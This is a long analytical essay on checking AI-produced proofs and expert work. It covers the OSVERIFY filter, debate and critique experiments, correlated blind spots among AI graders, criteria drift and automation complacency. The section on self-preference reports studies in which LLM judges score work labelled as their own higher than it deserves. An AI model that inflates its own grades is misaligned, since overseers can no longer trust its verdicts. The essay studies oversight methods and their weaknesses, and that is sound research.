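A model that is less reliable than referees can still save them work by filtering out bad proofs and leaving the rest for experts to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVERIFY, a system that aims to reject as many bad proofs as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a chosen cap. The cap matters because good proofs of hard results are rare, and nobody will read any that the filter rejects.

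In the notation used earlier, the number of proofs an expert has to read for each good one found is

1 + (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa*)

where *p* is the base rate, *b* is the false acceptance rate and *a* is the share of good proofs that the filter accepts. Once the cap has fixed the lowest acceptable *a*, the only way to save more work is to reduce *b*.

OSVERIFY separates finding errors from confirming them, because confirming a particular error is easier than searching a whole proof for one. First, a model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. Next, 16 model calls each label every proposed error, one error per call, as not real, minor or substantial. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" labels for any one error reaches a threshold.

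The baseline was voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's ability. The table shows results for one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with false rejections capped at 5%.

| Source of the proofs | Bad proofs rejected by voting | Bad proofs rejected by OSVERIFY | Cut in bad proofs that experts must read |
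|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam mathematics competition | 38% | 70% | 52% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69% | 85% | 50% |
| First Proof | 36% | 58% | 34% |

The average cut is 46%, and training the model that confirms errors raised it to 57%. Both figures measure improvement over voting, not over having no filter. If 5% of submitted research proofs were good, an expert with no filter would read 20 proofs for each good one. At the First Proof error rates, voting would reduce this to about 14 and OSVERIFY to about 9. The expert would read far fewer proofs, but most of them would still be wrong.

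The main results are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure performance. When they chose a threshold on separate proofs and tested it on the Putnam proofs, OSVERIFY rejected 45 of 58 bad proofs and 2 of 50 good ones, so the advantage seems real. But all the good Putnam proofs were official solutions and all the bad ones came from AI models, so differences in style may have helped OSVERIFY tell them apart. The First Proof set has only 35 good proofs, so a 5% cap on wrongful rejections allows just one.

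Nie and colleagues also ran OSVERIFY with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints. They report that it found mistakes in all 11, that human experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions still held after revision. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed, although one of the OSVERIFY researchers was also an author of that paper. These cases show that the system can find real errors in research, but not how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

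Experts' verdicts can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined the *Hard2Verify* solutions and changed five of the 42 "correct" verdicts to "incorrect". A human expert confirmed the changes. One solution claimed that whenever a rectangle is divided into smaller ones and no three share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A square with one rectangle across its top half and two side by side below is a simple counterexample. The original reviewers missed this mistake in all three rounds.

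### One gap, two grades

OSVERIFY needs a rule for deciding whether a gap is serious, and Nie and colleagues wrote different rules for different sets of proofs. For example, a proof might correctly state a lemma and say that it follows from a known kind of argument, but leave out the argument, which would take a specialist several pages to write.

The policy for *Hard2Verify* requires the rigor of an olympiad solution. If a proof omits a nontrivial argument needed for the result, the gap is substantial, even if the final answer is right and the strategy is clear. The policy for First Proof accepts expert-level sketches, so the same gap is minor if the proof states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, unless the checker has verified a reason why the route fails. The gap is still minor if the missing lemma is nontrivial, hard to supply, or would need more detail before publication.

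The difference makes some sense, because an olympiad solution is supposed to show that the contestant can supply the argument, whereas researchers often leave out steps that other specialists know. But a missing step is more dangerous in research, where the result may turn out to be false. The lenient policy suits a filter, because an expert will still read whatever passes. It would be a poor basis for a final verdict, since a proof could pass simply because nobody had found a reason why the missing argument fails.

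The policy in OSVERIFY is also more lenient than the rule First Proof's referees followed in June, which counted a gap as minor only if nobody would need to review the correction. It could pass a proof with a gap as large as the one that made ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 fail, if the proof sketched a plausible route. It might still reject ProofCouncil's answer for its irrelevant citations.

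The lower rejection rate on First Proof probably has two causes: research proofs are harder to check than olympiad proofs, and the checker was following a more lenient standard. A stricter standard would probably have made it reject more proofs, both good and bad.

### Critiques and the people who read them

A model that helps an expert can be allowed more mistakes than one that replaces the expert, as long as the expert notices them. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the research of that period, which found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

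*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more recent test on legal work. In a default judgment, a court decides a case because the defendant hasn't responded, and a reviewer has to confirm that the claim meets each legal requirement. An AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25%. They made 62% fewer errors on the requirement concerning the balance of the debt. These results compare assisted reviewers with unassisted ones, so they don't show whether the reviewers improved on the assistant's own verdicts.

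A critique can also influence the verdict too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small study in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but they illustrate how a shared critique could raise the agreement rate without making anyone more accurate.

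### When deferring would have been better

A study of people who supervise a model that knows more than they do should compare them with people who simply accept its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made this comparison with 192 non-experts. Each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned an AI model about the problem and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

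| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The participants improved a lot, but they would have done better by accepting every answer from the model. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both options. That half was right more often than the others when the model was wrong, but the two groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. In a second study, participants checked a model's answers by searching online, and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

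These were old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and stronger ones would be harder for people to beat. An influential 2022 experiment had been more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. They suggest that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. That works well while people know things the model doesn't, but there are fewer such things as models improve.

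*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also cites a review which found that people struggle to add value when the AI alone performs better than they do. An expert refereeing a proof in their own field may still have knowledge that the model lacks, so these results don't show that experts should defer to it.

### Debate before 507 people

In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than making one convincing. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy in experiments in 2023 and 2024.

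In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

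Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, and the final scores are only nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it leaves people more accurate than consultancy does.

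Even after a debate, people were wrong 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues also tested five commercial AI models as judges, and these chose the right answer 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A participant would have done much better by asking one of these models directly than by reading the debate. Debate is meant for cases where we can't trust a model's direct answer, but these questions didn't reproduce that situation.

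Some ways of combining people's verdicts improved accuracy. It rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident judges. Discussion within groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold.

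Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. So we can't assume that a result for human judges, or for one AI judge, will hold for other AI judges.

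### What two checkers miss together

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the errors in a large set of proofs. Together they will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 20% if they have exactly the same blind spots. In between, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for identical ones.

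AI checkers are likely to share errors because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A model that treats a false lemma as true may use it in a proof and then accept it in someone else's. Self-checking can make this worse. If a harness removes every error its model can recognise, only the errors it misses remain, and another copy of the model will probably miss many of them too.

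*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model graders on classifying how pairs of texts relate, for example as contradicting each other. The average correlation between two graders' mistakes was 0.39. In our example, two checkers with that correlation would together miss about 10% of errors, two and a half times as many as two independent checkers would.

The effect on larger panels is worse. A common formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth is

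*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For the nine graders, this gives 2.18. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. All nine were right on 290 items. If they gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

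*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker but still substantial effect for ten graders that mostly compared pairs of responses. The ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders, and varying the model family, prompt style or training run didn't remove the shared errors. Both studies used short items, so their numbers may not hold for long proofs. Some of the correlation may also come from mistakes in the reference answers, because a wrong reference answer makes every accurate grader appear wrong on the same item.

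Using different models seems to help with some tasks. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels of different models improved from 58% to 64%, while panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures from recent papers, in up to three rounds. The models claimed to have proved 55 and disproved 70. A new instance of the same model checked each answer. It accepted 80% to 85% of the answers from the first two rounds and all 17 from the third, in which GPT-6 Astra Pro worked on the conjectures that the earlier models had failed to resolve.

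The third-round answers may all be right, since GPT-6 Astra Pro was the strongest of the models. But shared blind spots could also produce a perfect acceptance rate, so the rate alone can't establish that the answers are right. Jenne and colleagues looked for obvious problems in the checks but didn't have experts verify the answers, and they don't claim that the acceptance rate measures correctness.

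### Whose name is on the work

*Self-preference* is a model grader's tendency to give its own work higher scores than the work deserves. It's hard to measure because the model's own work may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes a score intended to separate bias from real quality, but uses other AI models as the reference for quality. If those models share the grader's preferences or errors, the score will count some of the bias as real quality.

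In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models grade sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the graders didn't know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a selection was labelled as the grader's own and fell when it was labelled as coming from another source, whether or not the label was true.

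Removing the label is therefore an easy precaution, though it may not be enough for essays or proofs, where the style can reveal the author. It also doesn't prevent shared errors, because a grader that hasn't been told a proof is its own can still accept a false lemma it would have used itself.

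## Why do standards for acceptable work move as systems improve?

People decide what counts as acceptable work, even when an AI model does the grading, and their standards sometimes change. They may add, drop or reinterpret criteria, or keep the same criteria but require work to meet them at a higher or lower level. The same piece of work can therefore pass one year and fail the next. Some effects of better AI raise the standard and others lower it, and both can influence the same checker at once.

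### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

*Criteria drift* is a change in graders' criteria caused by the outputs they have seen. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named it in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine developers who build products on language models try a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that match those marks. Nearly all the developers worked on the same task, in which a model picks out named entities, such as companies, in 100 tweets.

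Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they noticed a new kind of fault, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Criteria drift can loosen a standard as well as tighten it. Two of the five had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most be proper nouns.

Grading some outputs before writing any criteria helped, but the developers who did this still refined their criteria later. One developer twice marked an output bad to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A grader's verdicts can therefore look stable after the grader has stopped believing in the standard behind them.

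The sessions lasted about an hour and the model didn't improve during them, so the study shows that seeing outputs changes people's criteria, not that better outputs do. But a better system produces new kinds of work, which should give graders more reasons to revise their criteria. For example, nobody needs a rule about copying a proof's structure without credit until an AI system can write a correct proof that way. First Proof's editors had to pass such a proof in June 2026, and in October the referees scored attribution separately. This looks like criteria drift in an institution, though the organisers may have had other reasons for the change.

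### Blue dots and unethical proposals

Graders' judgements can also shift when the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested this in seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue, each for half a second, and had to say whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for one group. By the end, that group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called "not blue". The other group's judgements hardly changed.

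The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed and paid people to be consistent. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common, and people called fewer dots blue.

The last study is the closest to expert checking. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then rejected ambiguous proposals more often than before.

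If reviewers of AI work behave the same way, their rejection rate can hide an improvement. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports from an AI system contain a serious error, and a reviewer rejects exactly those 20. A better version makes serious errors in only 5, but the reviewer now counts vague wording as serious and still rejects 20. In the reverse case, a journal that receives many bad AI papers might become more lenient about faults in all papers.

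The participants weren't experts and had little at stake, so the effect may be smaller among professional referees. But it extends beyond dots to judgements of body weight. In a study led by Sean Devine of McGill University, people's idea of a normal body weight for women changed when they saw a disproportionate number of thin bodies (reported in Dolan, 2022).

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, which is a more serious complication. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. Searchers become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas the people watching for blue dots became more willing.

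Checking expert work resembles both tasks. Deciding whether a visible gap in a proof is serious is like deciding whether a dot is blue, while looking for one false lemma in 200 pages is more like visual search. If the comparison holds, referees will judge visible flaws more harshly as AI systems improve, and will miss a larger share of the hidden errors. This is a conjecture that still needs to be tested on referees with real proofs.

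### Two tugs without working radios

A standard can also rise because a better way of working becomes available. The classic legal example is *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a shipping case decided by a US appeals court. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up, and each lost a barge off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and at least three of their masters had received that morning's weather forecast. The evening radio forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radios, which were their own property, weren't working.

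Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of these two had done what most of the trade did. Judge Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that it warned of dangers the crew couldn't learn about in any other way.

Later courts applied the same reasoning to expert work. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page of citations to the case, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held that it could set the standard of care itself and find doctors negligent.

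AI tools can raise the standard for mathematicians in the same way. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written solution to Erdős Problem 333 that he believed was new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature. Missing a reference is harder to excuse now that an AI model can do much of a search that could once take days in a library.

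This differs from the shift in the dot experiments, because Hand raised the standard deliberately and gave reasons that others could dispute. One could object that he applied a later standard to earlier conduct, since he wrote in 1932 that a tug owner could "now" get an adequate radio at small cost, and the voyage was in 1928. One company did supply radios, which is some evidence that they were already affordable, but not that every owner should have known it. The same objection applies to anyone who faults a 2023 report for lacking a check that only became easy in 2026.

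### Harder problems and finer tests

When AI systems do well on a test, researchers usually move to a harder one, as OpenAI did when it replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. A list of open problems becomes harder without anyone revising it, because the solved problems drop out. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who started erdosproblems.com in 2023, hoped for this, expecting modern methods to clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. According to Quanta Magazine, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones by August 2026.

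*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 68 of the 652 open problems into a benchmark. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

Those scores depend heavily on which problems Bloom chose, though they look poor beside what AI had already done that year. In May, a Google DeepMind team had announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The two success rates are almost the same, but the DeepMind team took whichever open problems somebody had already written in formal logic, while Bloom picked difficult ones from what was left three months later. Someone who compared only the percentages would conclude that AI had made no progress.

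A new test can also reveal existing faults by being finer rather than harder. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Their graders had scored one sentence at a time. Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare some of the same machine translations with human ones. On accuracy, the translators had no clear preference when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole articles. A translation may be accurate sentence by sentence but use different names for the same company.

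The translations hadn't changed between the two evaluations, and arguably the standard hadn't either. People who read the news have always wanted coherent articles, but the first test didn't measure coherence. METR's study of software maintainers is similar, because projects had conventions for readable code before anyone noticed that patches could pass a benchmark without following them. When a finer test lowers a system's score, it is therefore worth asking whether users cared about the newly measured quality before the test existed.

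### Fewer errors and less checking

A system's good record gives people a reason to check its work less, and this can let through more bad work than before the system improved. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are bad, and a reviewer who reads them all catches 80% of the bad ones, so four get through. If the system improves until only 5 in 100 are bad, a reviewer who still reads them all would miss one, but all five would get through if the reviewer stopped reading.

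Stopping review may still be reasonable, because the reviewer now has to read 25 reports to catch one bad one, up from about six. If a bad report does little harm, that time may be better spent elsewhere. But better reports do not always mean fewer bad ones in use.

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully than one should because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did flight tasks on a simulator while monitoring an automated system for failures. They missed far more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they monitored well when that was their only task. So a steady record seems most dangerous when the person checking is also busy with something else, as most expert reviewers are.

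Experiments with language models suggest the same. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, for example, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong. Researchers can also trust a model too much. Shankar and colleagues recall a preprint which claimed that GPT-4 could ace an MIT engineering and computer science exam. Others debunked it within hours, partly because the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers. But reviewers don't always become complacent. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, they left slightly more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable human ones.

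Overload also lowers the standard, because even reviewers who distrust the work may have no time to read it. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked. He said that no human had read them or was going to. The written rule still requires a correct proof, but in practice these papers only have to pass a check by another run of the AI.

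A hobbyist can avoid this by recruiting expert readers. Liam Price, who worked with Barreto, says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from AI. He has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each one, and then he and Barreto look for mathematicians willing to read the result. This works for a few good solutions, but not if thousands of people ask the same mathematicians. Overloaded experts may also refuse to read any AI-written proof, which would raise the false rejection rate.

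People also accept work that is good enough when improving it isn't worth the effort. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao assessed an AI-assisted write-up of the solution to Erdős Problem 728. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that he found an early version "somewhat clunky" but readable enough to convey the main ideas. He judged a revised version to be roughly at an acceptable standard for a research paper. The speed impressed him, since writing even one readable manuscript normally takes a long time.

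Tao's approach is much safer than the one taken by the two developers who changed "all" to "most" in their criterion. He named the shortfall, so a reader can decide whether it matters. Under the developers' new criterion, an output with a few wrong entities would pass without anyone recording a fault. They may have been right that a few exceptions did no harm, but someone who saw only the new pass rate would think the model had improved.

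### The goalposts dispute

People who are impressed by AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by redefining success each time a system achieves it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi complains that many people concede that AI is superhuman at exactly the things it has just done, then deny that this has implications for anything else. The essay also quotes Nabeel Qureshi, who received many messages saying that the results weren't really impressive and considered this a way of coping. If sceptics always respond this way, no result could change their minds.

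Sceptics who turn out to be wrong don't always respond by raising their standards. In January 2026, Daniel Litt put the models of the time at roughly the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that this assessment was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. When OpenAI announced ten more results in August, Litt called them "a big deal". He had underestimated how fast AI would improve, but he hadn't changed what he counted as an achievement.

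Sceptics can also read too much into a failure. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took one false claim about mathematics as a sign that OpenAI's path to very powerful systems was becoming less clear. That claim was weak evidence about what the company's next models could do.

Defenders of the sceptics reply that the old tests were only stand-ins for an ability, and they usually cite chess. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. When a computer without general intelligence beat the world champion, they could reasonably conclude that chess had been a poor test. On this view, replacing the test corrects a mistake about what it measured.

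In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Timothy Gowers describes his first reaction to the result. He misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

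A critic could say that Gowers found a reason to be less impressed within a day. But he had formed his view of what a proof would mean before he knew that there wasn't one, and he doesn't claim that the model did get lucky. He also suggests a way to measure difficulty directly. Suppose we give experts a series of hints, coded as *k* binary digits, that lets them reconstruct a proof in time *t*. Experts without the hints could try all 2*ᵏ* possible codes, so the difficulty of the proof is something like

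2*ᵏ* + *t*

By this measure, a proof is hard if even a good expert needs many hints. The hint "Look for a counterexample" might take only one digit, since the alternative is "look for a proof". Gowers thinks it should count for more here, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture and he had never thought of trying to disprove it. The measure is still informal, but mathematicians could apply it equally to proofs by humans and by AI.

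Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release. If the other proofs are right, anyone who meant it when they discounted the May result for being a counterexample should be more impressed by most of the October ones. Someone who instead finds a new reason to dismiss them is open to the critics' complaint.

It also helps to ask whether people have ever demanded the same of humans. After the October release, some objected that the results had no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct applications either, but thinks the objection misunderstands how mathematical progress eventually helps science and technology. Mathematicians have always given each other credit for results without applications, so requiring applications only of AI moves the goalposts. The demand that a proof give people understanding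 is different, because mathematicians made it of human proofs long before AI could write any.

Some objections aren't about the standard of the work. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release partly because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." That may be a fair complaint about how companies treat a profession, but it would apply however good or bad the proof was.

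### Thomas Bloom's three verdicts

Bloom is a good test case for the complaint because he publicly rejected one of OpenAI's claims about Erdős problems and then praised two later ones.

The first claim came in October 2025, when Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

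| | October 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI claimed | Solutions to ten Erdős problems | A disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Ten advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems |
| Had someone already published the solution? | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Bloom's verdict | "A dramatic misrepresentation" | "Surprising and impressive" | "Big news" |

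Bloom first judged the work by whether the model had solved a problem that nobody had solved before. The later work meets that criterion, but the October work does not. If he had adopted a more lenient criterion by August, we would expect him to excuse the October claim too, but nothing he said later does so. The simplest explanation is therefore that the work changed while his criterion for a new solution stayed the same. Even in October, he was objecting to Weil's description of what GPT-5 had done. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, though easy to misunderstand.

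One could object that the August results also came from the literature. The best known of them concerns *sofic* groups. A group is a mathematical description of a set of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can approximate it as closely as we like. Since 1999, nobody had found a group that wasn't sofic or proved that all groups are. OpenAI's model constructed a group that isn't sofic, but the Rényi Institute (2026) points out that the proof relies on two central results by its researcher Gábor Kun, one of them with Andreas Thom.

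Nearly all mathematics relies on earlier results, though, so what matters is how much of the solution already existed. Following Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution towards combining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. They admit that a particular solution can be hard to place. The October 2025 claim is an easy case, because complete solutions were already in print. Bloom made the same distinction about the May result when he told The Indian Express, in *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, that the model had understood papers well enough "to apply them in new ways".

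Bloom considered further criteria once a result was new. In his remarks on the unit distance proof, he asks whether it has taught mathematicians anything about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but it gave them no powerful new geometric tools. He also writes that he was slightly less surprised on learning that the result was a counterexample. These are judgements of importance, and they did not apply to the October claim because there was no new result to assess.

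The problems that Bloom considers a good test have clearly become harder. In April 2026 he published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, because AI solutions to much easier ones had led some people to think that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. The list included the unit distance problem, which was solved a month later. When he later chose the 68 problems for the benchmark, he selected all of them for difficulty. He also told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't done anything interesting in category theory, a more abstract field. None of this moves the goalposts in the critics' sense, because he hasn't withdrawn credit for anything that AI has already solved.

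The evidence for Bloom's August verdict is thin. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) quotes only the words "big news" and reports that he rated the results above the unit distance counterexample. Bloom had helped to verify that counterexample, so he isn't a complete outsider, but ranking the August results above it does little to promote his own contribution. He was also judging a favourable sample. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) calls the ten results a selection, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had tried other major problems without success. Bloom's praise is therefore evidence that the model could produce important new mathematics, but not of how often it succeeded.

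## How can a change of standard be told from a change in quality?

An acceptance rate can stay almost flat even when quality improves a lot, if the standard rises too. Suppose a consultancy has an AI system write market reports, and senior analysts accept or reject each one. They accepted 60% of the reports last year and 62% this year. The analysts then regrade last year's reports, mixed in with new ones so that they can't tell which year each comes from, and accept only 40% of the old reports.

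At today's standard, then, quality has risen by 22 percentage points, from 40% to 62%. The old reports haven't changed, so their fall from 60% to 40% must come from the grading, and the stricter standard has taken away 20 points:

62 − 60 = (62 − 40) + (40 − 60) = 22 − 20

The 60% and the 62% alone can't show this, because they would be the same if the standard had never moved, or if it had become looser while the reports got worse. The regrade also has to be fairly large. With 100 reports from each year, the 22-point gain would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so it would show that quality rose but not by how much.

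### Last year's standard or this year's

The gain of 22 points applies to this year's standard, and the result may be very different if we ask how many of this year's reports the analysts would have accepted last year. Suppose each report is excellent, adequate or poor, and that the analysts accepted excellent and adequate reports last year but accept only excellent ones now. The table gives two possibilities for this year's reports.

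| Out of 100 reports | Excellent | Adequate | Poor | Accepted at last year's standard | Accepted at this year's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| This year, if few are poor | 62 | 28 | 10 | 90 | 62 |
| This year, if many are poor | 62 | 3 | 35 | 65 | 62 |

The consultancy's three figures (60%, 62% and 40%) fit two different cases. If few of the new reports are poor, better quality raised the acceptance rate by 30 points at last year's standard, and the stricter standard lowered it by 28. If many are poor, better quality raised the rate by only 5 points, and the stricter standard lowered it by 3. The figures fit both cases because an improvement changes the acceptance rate only when it lifts a report over the pass mark, and last year's pass mark was lower.

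Economists have the same difficulty measuring inflation, because the result depends on whether they price last year's shopping basket or this year's. They often average the two results. Doing that here would give a quality gain of 26 points in the first case. But it's usually better to pick the standard that fits the question. A client deciding whether to buy reports now needs today's standard. Someone checking a prediction that the analysts would accept 80% of reports within a year needs the standard used when the prediction was made. The earlier standard is harder to recover, because the analysts can't forget what they have learned since.

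### Anchor items

The old reports in this example are *anchor items*, pieces of work that graders later regrade to check whether the standard has changed. They should be a random sample of all submitted work, including rejected work.

Regrading only accepted work makes the standard seem to have risen even when it hasn't. The checker in the earlier example accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. If 57% of the reports are good, it accepts 60% of all the reports. If it then regrades only those it accepted, at the same standard, it passes about 80% of them, because some bad reports got through by luck the first time. The second NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, although both served the same conference in the same year.

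Jiang and colleagues regraded AI work after changing the checker. In one version of their harness, the AI agents that wrote the steps of a proof also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier then re-reviewed 206 of the accepted steps and rejected 20, and the researchers withdrew one of the seven problems they had counted as solved, lowering the score to six although the work was the same. Regrading only accepted steps can't raise a score, but in this case there were hardly any rejected steps to regrade.

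Anchor items can also mislead for other reasons. Graders may recognise them, especially if the items are published or come from older AI systems with a distinctive style. Anchors can also go out of date. If analysts reject last year's report because its prices are a year old, the calculation will wrongly count this as a stricter standard. The anchors may even change the standard they are meant to measure. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people called fewer dots blue when blue dots became more common, so a large batch of bad old reports might make graders more lenient towards doubtful new ones. Using only a few anchors reduces that risk but makes the estimate less precise. Grading 100 anchors would take experts 250 hours at the pace of the *Hard2Verify* annotators.

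### Frozen rubrics and frozen graders

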